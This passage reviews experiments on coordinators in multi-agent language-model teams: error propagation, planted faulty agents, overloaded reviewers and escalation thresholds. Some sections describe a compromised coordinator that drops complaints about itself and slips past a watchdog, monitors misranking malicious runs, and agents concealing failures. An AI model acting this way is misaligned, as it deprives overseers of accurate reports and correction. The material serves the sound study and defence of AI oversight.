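Even a coordinator that screens badly could be worth having if teams without one do worse. Several research groups have therefore given the same tasks to teams with and without a coordinator. Most of these experiments measure only the quality of the finished work, so they don't show how often coordinators miss bad messages or wrongly stop good ones.

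### Five structures on six kinds of task

In the largest comparison, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The structures were:

- a single agent that did all the work
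- an "independent" team of three agents that never communicated, whose outputs the software merged without any cross-check
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator gave work to three subordinates, checked their reports and combined them, over up to five rounds
- a decentralised team of three equal agents that debated for three rounds and then voted
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct messages between subordinates.

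Kim and colleagues gave all of them the same tools and instructions, and matched total reasoning at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table compares three of the teams with the single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% counts as +20%.

| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74% | +81% |
| Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +6% | −1% |
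| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Terminal tasks | +2% | −6% | −19% |
| Sequential planning | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. These tasks divide easily, since one agent can study a company's revenue while others look at its costs and market. But the independent team gained 57% with no coordinator to check the agents' work, so most of the benefit probably came from having several agents rather than from screening.

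The planning tasks came from the building game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The centralised team scored 50.3% lower on them than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stones into place and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one subordinate to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third subordinate's work was necessary.

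On terminal tasks, where agents type commands into a computer, the centralised team scored 19.2% lower than a single agent, while the independent team did about as well as a single agent. Each model attempted only 20 of these tasks with each structure, so any one score could be off by about 20 percentage points. The averages over all the models are more reliable, but they still come from the same 20 tasks.

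The debating peers did better than the centralised team on four of the six benchmarks, so criticism from peers seems at least as useful as checks by a coordinator in teams this small.

The centralised team also took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent (an overhead of 285%). Both used about the same total number of tokens, so the team had only about a quarter as many per turn as the single agent. The losses might be smaller if the team could use more tokens.

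Newer models may gain more from a coordinator. Kim and colleagues had found that a coordinator made no difference on average in web research. They later tried GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, which succeeded on 34% to 45% of the tasks alone and 44% to 48% under a coordinator.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on web research. For all three companies' models, strong subordinates under a weak coordinator did better than weak subordinates under a strong one, by two to five percentage points. With OpenAI's models, the success rates were 21% and 19%, compared with 34% when every agent was strong. The gaps between the two mixed teams are too small to mean much with 100 tasks, but they suggest that designers shouldn't expect a strong coordinator to make up for weak subordinates, perhaps because it can't report facts that they never found.

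### What the figures 4.4 and 17.2 measure

This study is best known for its "error amplification" figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google blog post about the first version of the study, defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. It called the coordinator a "validation bottleneck" that catches errors. A reader could easily conclude that a coordinator stops about three-quarters of the errors that would otherwise get through.

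The revised paper distinguishes two measures of amplification. The figures of 4.4 and 17.2 are trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues derive from the tokens in the agents' logs. This measure reflects extra work during the task, whether or not the final answer is wrong. Task-level amplification, which compares how often a team fails with how often a single agent fails, is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

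17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. On the original four benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure also isn't comparable with the amplification factor in Banu's hub theorem, which can't exceed 3 for a team of three. The average success rates on those benchmarks differ much less than the trace-level figures do. They were 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% with a coordinator, 47.7% for debating peers and 37.0% for independent teams.

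Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance either (p = 0.658, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Its effect seemed to vary with how well a single agent could do the task (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the testing of 19 predictors. Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per structure for all the benchmarks, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the structures.

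Their breakdown by type of error is more informative about screening:

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Errors in calculations | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Forgotten context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failures of coordination | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

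The centralised team had fewer contradictions than the independent team and forgot established facts much less often. This is evidence that coordinators catch some errors, although debate among equals gave most of the same benefit. The table doesn't count correct findings that a coordinator dropped. If coordinators dropped many, that could help explain why fewer errors didn't lead to more successes, but so could the overhead.

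### Planted faults and second answers

An older experiment favours hierarchies more clearly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, planted one faulty agent in each of six existing systems that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it would make subtle mistakes or used a program to insert mistakes into its messages. The systems wrote programs, solved maths problems, translated sentences and judged texts, and were scored from 0 to 100.

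| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher agent over agents that talk with each other | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the higher agent always seeing several answers to the same sub-task. In one hierarchical system, two agents debated a question and a judge decided. Only one debater was faulty, so the judge also had an answer from a sound agent. In a linear chain, a tester received just one program from one programmer. Redundancy, rather than hierarchy itself, may therefore account for much of the advantage.

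That matters because most coordinators divide work instead of duplicating it, so, as in the backup example, they have no second answer to compare with a faulty one.

The systems were also not all tested on the same tasks. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only the programming task, where faults lowered performance by 22.6 points on average, compared with 4.7 in translation. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This difference may have made the hierarchies look more resilient than they were, depending on how Huang and colleagues weighted the tasks.

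Their attempts at repair show that a linear chain can recover without a second answer. In one chain, a faulty programmer cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies:

| Remedy | Score with the faulty agent | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 76.2 |
| Agents may challenge what they receive | 70.7 | 74.6 |
| An extra agent checks and corrects every message | 74.4 | 76.4 |
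| Both | 75.0 | 76.8 |

The extra agent undid most of the damage, as designers hope a coordinator will, and, judging by the score of 76.4, did little harm to correct work. This is one of the few experiments that tested a screener on both sound and faulty messages. But the messages contained short programs, and a model can often find a mistake in a program just by reading it. Reading a subordinate's message isn't enough to tell whether the subordinate really did something it reports, such as opening a backup file.

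Even with programs, a false reassurance could deceive the agents. When Huang and colleagues added a comment to a faulty program saying that the bug had been corrected, all six systems, including both hierarchies, accepted it. Without the comment, the agents had noticed the error. The models in Advani's tests similarly gave too much weight to confident closing messages.

Later studies planted other kinds of fault, and hierarchies did less well in several of them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in the communication between agents. When a message with necessary evidence failed to arrive, the success rate of flat teams was 66.6 percentage points higher than that of hierarchical teams. In the flat teams, the evidence could still reach the later agents by a second, direct route, which the hierarchies lacked. This supports Downs's advice to give people at the top channels that bypass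 the middle.

However, the second route did little to reduce failures that nobody noticed. In one matched set of runs, hierarchical teams failed 94.7% of the time and flat teams 32.1%. Silent failures made up about 17% of all runs for both structures, so the flat structure mostly prevented failures that would have been noticed anyway.

Information can also be lost when reports are merged. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked pieces of information through teams with different layouts. Results differed mainly between layouts where agents could send information directly to the agents that needed it and layouts where it had to pass through others, such as chains and trees. Where several branches met, the marked item often arrived through one branch but was missing from the merged response. A coordinator that combines its subordinates' reports is in the same position. If the missing item is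 a warning that only one subordinate raised, the effect is a wrongful stop, even if the coordinator never decided to withhold anything.

A coordinator can also spread errors, because every subordinate hears from it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error in a team much like an infection. The error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ,

where β is how readily an agent takes over an error from another, δ is how quickly agents drop errors, and ρ is larger when the agents have more links. In experiments with planted errors, teams built around a hub soon reached the point where the error had spread as far as it could. It built up more slowly in decentralised teams.

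Two other studies are more favourable to hierarchies or to features they often have. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams generally withstood faults better with more agents and more links, which fits the redundancy explanation. In one case study with equal numbers of agents and links, a hierarchical layout did better than one with a single centre, but rewriting the agents' instructions also helped considerably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which teams with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made a one-way pipeline collapse. A coordinator that can send a report back to its author creates such a loop, but flat teams can also have them.

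These results conflict less than they seem to. The higher agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments chose between rival answers, which is easier when one agent sees them all. The hierarchies in *When Messages Go Wrong* had to deliver a fact that travelled by a single route, so adding an agent in the middle created another place where the fact could get lost. Warnings from subordinates are usually more like the second case.

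### A visible leader, a hidden coordinator or none

The results of all these experiments may depend on whether the other agents know that a coordinator exists. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested this in 365 sessions with teams of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader that summarised the discussion under its own name. Others had a hidden coordinator that edited and redistributed messages, which the other agents received as automatic updates to team policy. The remaining teams were flat. Some teams of each kind also received a long list of ethical rules.

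In 185 of the sessions, the team reviewed the specification of an app for employees' wellbeing. In 125 of these, the specification contained three planted flaws:

- It required data to be processed immediately but also held back for a daily batch.
- It included search code that would let an attacker into the database.
- It collected detailed information about employees' behaviour and hid the way to opt out.

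Every team found at least one flaw, and the detection rate for each flaw was at least 98%. Team structure made no difference, which is unsurprising because even the flat teams found nearly everything. A harder review might have shown a difference between the structures.

The scoring also weakens the result. Fukui counted keywords, which appeared in all 60 sessions where the specification had no planted flaws. Words about privacy and ethics still averaged 20.5 per session there, compared with 28.6 in the other sessions. The counts for the other two flaws differed more between the two kinds of session, but the method can't show how often teams raised false alarms. The task also didn't test whether a coordinator would pass on a warning, because the whole team could see the agents' public remarks.

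In the other 180 sessions, the agents shared a building whose automated manager made increasingly coercive demands, ending with an order to choose one of them to put out in the cold. Fukui, a psychiatrist, scored each team on what he called dissociation. A team scored higher if its agents wrote more in a private channel and used more protective language and fewer sexual words. Among teams with the ethical rules, those with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader. Fukui concludes that hidden coordination distorts agents' internal states in ways that tests of their output don't detect.

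The evidence for this is weak. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether the keywords measure what they are supposed to. Hidden coordinators used the private channel for 43.7% of their actions, compared with 11.2% for the other agents in their teams and 21.5% for visible leaders. The gap between hidden coordinators and their teammates was the largest difference, and Fukui had not predicted it. But hidden coordinators were told that the other members could not directly see their remarks, so they had less reason to speak publicly. Their teammates had no such instruction, yet they used the private channel more than agents in flat teams did (11.2% of actions compared with 6.1%). That smaller difference is harder to explain by the instructions, but it shows only where the agents wrote, not whether they judged messages worse.

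Fukui publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis methods after finishing the sessions about the building, while the reviews were still running, and began the analysis after that. This gives some protection against choosing a method to suit the results, though less than registering before collecting any data.

### Making one agent the boss

Other experiments changed only part of a team's structure. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports a preplanned test of whether a coordinator helps programming teams when tasks conflict. Early results suggested that it does, but later results did not confirm this, and a planned comparison with flat teams was inconclusive.

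A coordinator reduced duplicated work in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026), in which agents searched for new materials. It raised the share of distinct choices by 1.8 to 11.7 percentage points in three sets of runs, though the teams still repeated most of their choices. The coordinator made its choices in a fixed order, while the flat teams' agents all chose at once, so flat teams might have done as well if their agents had taken turns. The benefit comes from assigning work, which a coordinator can do well without being good at judging the reports that come back.

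Anthropic tried an even lighter form of hierarchy by changing only the instructions it gave to groups of up to 80 agents, which had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In one version, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it specified the teams, and in a third, it named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players, so a small benefit from having a CEO could easily have gone unnoticed.

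The model made much more difference than the instructions. A group of 80 agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly by keeping to separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

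Naming a CEO also did not force reports to go through it. All the agents could still warn one another through a shared forum and a shared code store, and the CEO had no power to stop those messages. The experiment therefore tested whether a boss improves the division of work.

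## Experiments on a confused, compromised or overloaded coordinator

Most coordinators in the experiments so far had a correct description of the task, no hostile influence and a manageable amount to read. In practice, any of these conditions may fail. A coordinator is confused if its context contains something false about the task, compromised if it works against the people it is supposed to serve, and overloaded if it receives more than it can judge well.

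### A confused coordinator

A single false entry in the coordinator's context can cause a wrongful stop, a miss and a distortion. In the backup example, suppose a faulty note lists Thursday's move as 128 gigabytes when it was really 20. The coordinator does the subtraction, as a careful one should, finds that the figures match and closes a true warning. It would also accept a mistaken report that the backup is complete, because the report fits the note, and it would give the top agent the wrong size as a fact.

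Two experiments suggest that an error in a coordinator does more harm than one in a subordinate. *From Spark to Fire* planted a falsehood in teams built with CrewAI and LangGraph, two toolkits for programming agents. Every agent in both systems adopted the falsehood when it started with the coordinator, compared with 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a subordinate.

The low figures for subordinates could mean that the coordinators screened well, or only that they left the falsehood out for lack of space. In both systems a subordinate's output could reach the other agents only through the coordinator, so either would have stopped the falsehood from spreading. Planting a true and important statement in the same place would help to tell these explanations apart.

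Huang and colleagues measured the effect on finished programs. In Camel, where one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, the score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Both systems scored lower when the instructor or manager was faulty, though the gaps are modest and the models are out of date. The two hierarchies that lost only 5.5 points in the main experiment were different systems. In those, Huang and colleagues made only a debater or a solver faulty, never the agent that judged their work, so the small loss is not evidence that a hierarchy can withstand a faulty coordinator.

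Coordinators also make such errors when no experimenter induces them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) traced 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, to coordinators or planners, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found ten failed runs in which a manager had given its group a garbled or substituted task. Subordinates given the wrong task can send honest, accurate reports that are still useless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a coordinator's inaccurate summary can erase subordinates' correct findings.

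### Predicting how far an error spreads

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the damage to a whole team from measurements of its individual agents. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts with pairs of runs on the same question, one normal and one with a planted error. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

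REPA then describes each agent with two equations:

change in input = A × (changes arriving from the planted error and from earlier agents)

change in output = M × (change in input).

A and M are tables of numbers estimated from the paired runs. A describes how the incoming changes combine, and M describes how strongly the agent responds. An agent that notices and corrects errors has a small M. REPA predicts the change in the final answer by following the planted error through the team and applying A and M at each agent in turn.

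A simplified example with one kind of error shows why its position matters. Suppose two subordinates each have an M of 0.8, the coordinator gives their reports equal weight, and its own M is 0.9. An error of size 1 then has these effects:

| Where the error enters | Calculation | Change in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One subordinate | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Both subordinates | (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) × 0.9 | 0.72 |
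| The coordinator | 1 × 0.9 | 0.90 |

The coordinator does the most damage here because no later agent dampens its error and no sound report dilutes it.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six team structures, one of them hierarchical, on questions they had not used to estimate A and M. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the conditions averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. REPA is therefore more useful for finding fragile arrangements than for estimating how much harm an error will do.

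They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten sets. Seven sets cover subjects such as DNA, photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and three come from existing tests that require combining facts from several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the ten sets. REPA ranked the conditions well for both DNA and photosynthesis, but its average error in size was much larger for photosynthesis (0.39) than for DNA (0.02).

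In the main experiments, the damage depended heavily on how many agents received the error. A factual error in the input shared by the whole team lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The damage also depended on the team's structure. When the shared input contained a factual error, the accuracy of teams running on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 38% to 8% if all the agents could exchange messages, but only from 34% to 28% if the team worked in rounds of feedback.

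Yu and colleagues don't report coordinators and subordinates separately. But if a coordinator puts the same false statement into every brief, its team is close to the shared-input condition, and comparing the subordinates' reports won't reveal the error.

REPA can also help locate a faulty agent. It works out how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it, then selects the agent with the largest unexplained remainder. In a test with one disabled agent, it identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had changed most. But the fault was obvious, because the disabled agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer. The method also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which an operator rarely has during real work.

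### A compromised coordinator

A compromised coordinator is a different kind of problem from a confused one, because it also controls whether complaints about itself are passed upward. In a strict hierarchy, a subordinate that notices its coordinator doing something wrong can report this only to the coordinator, which can drop the complaint or pass it on as a fault in the subordinate. The coordinator also writes the briefs, so it can discourage complaints before any subordinate makes one.

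Average error rates are a poor measure of this danger. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 messages are important, and each coordinator wrongly stops 10% of them. Suppose two of the 20 are complaints about the coordinator, and it stops those two but passes the other 18. It still wrongly stops 10% of the important messages, but the complaints never get through, however often the subordinates repeat them. A sound coordinator would have passed each complaint with a probability of 90%.

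An auditor who reads a random 5% of the subordinates' original messages has just under a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two complaints. Searching the originals for any mention of the coordinator would be more effective, provided the coordinator can't edit them.

A coordinator can also judge poorly without being compromised. Mao and colleagues found that things other than evidence, such as the labels subordinates display, can sway its trust.

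Scarab's watchdog deals with part of the problem, since it sends alerts about a coordinator to that coordinator's superior. But a coordinator can quietly drop a complaint without doing anything the watchdog would flag. Alerts about the subordinates still go to the compromised coordinator, which can approve whatever they were doing.

### An overloaded coordinator

In the queue model, overload delays work but doesn't lower its quality. Studies from 2026 show that language models also judge less well when they have more to read. These studies mostly tested models that review the record of a single agent's work, which is close to what a coordinator does when it checks a report against the evidence.

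*AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge each step of an agent's work and find the first error. Their success at finding it fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of the records, though the leading models generally declined less than smaller open ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also found that models had more trouble identifying the decisive error in longer records, which contain more minor errors. The failed runs it sampled had 7.6 errors on average, only one of them decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A coordinator receiving reports of all these errors would see many accurate warnings that no longer matter.

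The decline varies widely between models. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven reviewers that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Because their results on short sessions did not predict this drop, a designer has to test a coordinator with as much material as it will receive in use. Zeng found that one extra question hardly affected a strong relay, but this is little reassurance because the briefs were short.

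Overload can cause wrongful stops as well as misses. *Paranoid Monitors* found that, in contexts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard reviewers gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Making such a reviewer stricter or more lenient would not help, because it ranks the runs in the wrong order.

Reviewers raise some false alarms even when nobody is trying to overload them. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five AI supervisors watched agents at work and could intervene. They intervened in 21 of the 149 cases (14%) where the agent was going to succeed. Interrupting a run is different from withholding a message, however.

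A long context can also make a model give up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that models on long searches abandoned the task or gave hesitant wrong answers well before their contexts were full. Wrong answers given early in a search were more often confident. Telling the models to continue had little effect. Hesitation is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, if the next summary preserves it.

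Some coordinators create their own overload by delegating too much. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a programming run in which the main agent started many subordinates and waited for all their reports before writing anything. The main agent ran out of time with none of 785 tests passed. In another run, a technical limit interrupted a subordinate that was looking for faults, and the main agent neither restarted it nor took over the check. A coordinator that takes this silence to mean that all is well commits a miss without receiving any false message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing for this by delaying one subordinate and checking whether the coordinator distinguishes missing evidence from late or conflicting evidence.

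### Shortening messages to reduce the load

One remedy is to clean up messages before a busy agent reads them. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SupervisorAgent, which does this during a run. A simple program watches for errors, repeated actions, texts of more than 3,000 characters and finished reports from subordinates. When it finds one, it calls a language model, which can approve the step, add advice, replace the text with a shorter or corrected version, or start another agent to check a fact. The trigger determines which of these actions the model may take.

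Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to an existing agent system, Smolagent:

| Test | Score without it | Score with it | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research questions (GAIA) | 50.9 | 50.9 | −30% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 92.1 | 92.7 | −24% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 30.0 | 36.7 | −19% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers (GSM-hard) | 74.3 | 75.5 | −9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 85.7 | 84.4 | −7% |
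| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 81.1 | 79.8 | −6% |

The token figures include SupervisorAgent's own use. With SupervisorAgent, the average GAIA task took 321 seconds instead of 234, or 37% longer. Without the shortening, the token saving on GAIA fell from 30% to 16%. Without the error correction, the success rate fell by three percentage points, or about five questions, so most of the clear benefit is in tokens saved.

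A good summary can be very short. In one GAIA task, the agents had to find the meat mentioned in a story on a dog-harness maker's website. SupervisorAgent cut a subordinate's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438 and kept both the answer, bacon, and the sentence that supported it.

In another system, OAgents, single inputs sometimes exceeded 200,000 characters. Lin and colleagues warn that SupervisorAgent may omit or invent critical details at that length, but they don't measure how often this happens. On 30 expensive tasks with OAgents, it used 39% fewer tokens and left the success rate unchanged, so any such errors caused no net loss in success. But a final answer can be right even if the summary has lost a warning about something else.

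Lin and colleagues also found that removing too much apparent clutter could harm performance. Agents used web page structure, and notices that a text had been cut off, to decide where to look next. A coordinator that deletes such a notice as noise removes the only sign that the report is incomplete.

Another weakness is in what triggers SupervisorAgent to act. When a subordinate finishes, the program condenses the subordinate's report instead of verifying it, so it could shorten a false but orderly report without correcting it. Lin and colleagues add that the program may intervene too rarely with strong models, because their errors are subtler.

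### A direct route to the final recipient

Shortening does nothing about a confused or compromised coordinator. A second route past the coordinator can help with all three failures. Suppose an important message has to pass three levels, and each is sound, meaning that it passes the message on intact, with probability 0.98. If the levels fail independently, the message arrives with probability

0.98³ = 0.941.

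If a copy travels by another path of three levels, and the two paths also fail independently, the probability that at least one copy arrives is

1 − (1 − 0.941)² = 0.9965.

The share of important messages lost falls from 5.9% to 0.35%. Adding a direct route that bypasses the coordinators reduces the loss further. If that route works with probability 0.98, the combined routes deliver 99.88% of important messages.

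The price is more messages. A complete second path doubles the number that coordinators handle, and the final recipient may get everything twice. Reserving the direct route for urgent messages is cheaper, but relies on the subordinates' judgement. Take the earlier example of three levels that each stop 80% of the noise and 10% of the important messages, and suppose that subordinates mark 90% of the important messages and 5% of the noise as urgent:

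| Arrangement | Important messages arriving, out of 20 | Messages to read, including duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators only | 14.6 | 22 |
| Coordinators, plus a direct route for urgent messages | 19.5 | 89 |
| Every message sent directly | 20 | 1,000 |

The direct route delivers almost five alarms that would otherwise be lost, but it adds 67 messages, or about 14 for each alarm. That is worthwhile if an alarm concerns the only copy of the invoices. But the extra messages can wear out the recipient's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who face more output than they can review start to trust it too readily or approve requests by reflex, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

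The 99.65% figure also depends on the two paths failing independently, which is unlikely if their coordinators run on the same model. If the failures have a correlation of 0.1, the share of messages lost on both paths rises from 0.35% to 0.9%. At a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 3.1%, and the second path prevents less than half of the losses. Shared evidence also makes failures correlated, as the damage from errors in Yu and colleagues' shared input suggests. If coordinators on both paths consult the faulty note about Thursday's move, they may both close the warning.

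A designer can avoid much of this by having a program, rather than a model, deliver the subordinate's words unchanged along the second route. Both routes still depend on the subordinate, so if it never detects the small file, neither will carry a warning.

The direct route is most valuable when the coordinator is compromised. It raises the chance that a complaint this coordinator would always block gets through from 0 to 98%, as long as the coordinator can't close the route or intercept its messages. The subordinates must also learn about the route from standing instructions that the coordinator didn't write. The final recipient can then compare the messages that arrive directly with those the coordinator passes on, and investigate any important message that came by only one route.

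## Experiments on when agents escalate

A coordinator can screen only the problems that its subordinates raise. Some subordinates conceal failures, but an agent can also stay silent because it wrongly believes it has solved the problem. The coordinator must also decide what to raise with the level above it, so a problem can stop at any level even if no agent dismisses it. Garicano's model of passing up hard cases assumes that workers know which cases are too hard for them. Several experiments test whether AI agents know this.

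### The threshold for asking

Under Ao and colleagues' rule, an agent should refer a case when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the loss from asking. Let p be the probability that the agent's own decision is right, and suppose that asking always leads to the right decision. The agent should then escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking.

Suppose an agent is right with probability p, and the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for asking. At p = 95%, acting alone has an average penalty of 5, the same as asking, so the agent should ask whenever p is below 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises the expected penalty if the agent's estimate of p is accurate.

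An overconfident agent can follow this rule and still do badly. If it is 97% confident but right only 80% of the time, it doesn't escalate and loses 20 on average, instead of the 5 it would lose by escalating.

The threshold should also differ between levels. Asking a coordinator uses some of its context, while asking a person may wake them. If the penalty for asking the coordinator is only 0.5, a subordinate should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.5%. But a subordinate often lacks the information to judge how much harm an error would do. The one that checks the backup, for example, has no information about the erasure at six.

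### How models decide, and how well they know p

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the escalation thresholds of eight models on tasks with recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model read a case and a note on how often a simple statistical rule was right in such cases. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. They varied the accuracy stated in the note to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

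That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would mostly escalate even when certain to be right. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as asking, and 91% if it is about 11 times as bad. A designer who swaps one model for another could therefore change how often agents escalate to a coordinator without changing any instructions.

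Telling the model the costs helped most when it also had room to reason. With errors four times as costly as escalating, the right threshold is 75%, and the models made the right choice this often:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No information on costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training the Qwen model to write out the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the note giving the accuracy figure, p, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up its own figure. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate p, which agents at work are rarely given.

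In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents' estimates of success on 100 hard programming tasks. After each attempt, another agent running on the same model examined the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
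| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, but other models have also been overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested, on much shorter tasks that the models had not yet attempted.

The estimates also hardly distinguished good work from bad, which is a more serious problem than being too high. On the measure Advani used, where guessing scores 0.5, they scored between 0.51 and 0.58. If all the estimates were too high by the same amount, a designer could subtract the excess, but an agent that can't tell its good work from its bad can only ask every time or never.

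Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that the agent went on to solve. A rule to escalate whenever confidence dropped would have been about as likely to interrupt work that was going well as work that was failing.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The share of failed attempts that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell as much for successful attempts as for failed ones. The other two models' estimates fell more for failed attempts, though the difference could be due to chance.

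### Asking for help partway through

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent decides after each step whether to continue. A junior model writes an answer one step at a time. Signals such as its confidence in the next word update B, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right. The junior can take another step, which carries a small penalty, or hand the task to a senior model, which carries a larger penalty, γ. A wrong answer carries a penalty L, and the senior is right with probability q.

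At the last step, the junior should hand over if

B < q − γ/L.

If the senior is always right, this is the earlier rule. If the senior is right 90% of the time, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 95% to 85%, because asking no longer guarantees a right answer.

Before the last step, waiting has some value because the next signal may resolve the doubt. Shaikh works backwards from the last step to find the best thresholds for handing over to the senior. In a simulation with 40 steps, these stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, then jumped to 75%. A simpler rule left out the value of waiting and was based only on whether handing over immediately was better than finishing alone. Its threshold began at 83%, above the junior's 60% chance of success, so it often led to a handover after a single signal.

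| Policy in the simulation | Right answers | Tasks handed over | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0% | 0.080 |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 100% | 0.150 |
| Simpler rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.111 |

Shaikh warns against giving any weight to the margin over the senior. That margin arises because the simulated senior does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

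The theory also puts an upper limit on the harm from bad estimates. At the threshold where acting and asking have the same expected loss, the average extra loss is at most L times the average error in B. In the earlier example, the agent's estimate is 17 percentage points too high and an error causes a loss of 100, so the limit is 17, and the actual extra loss is 15.

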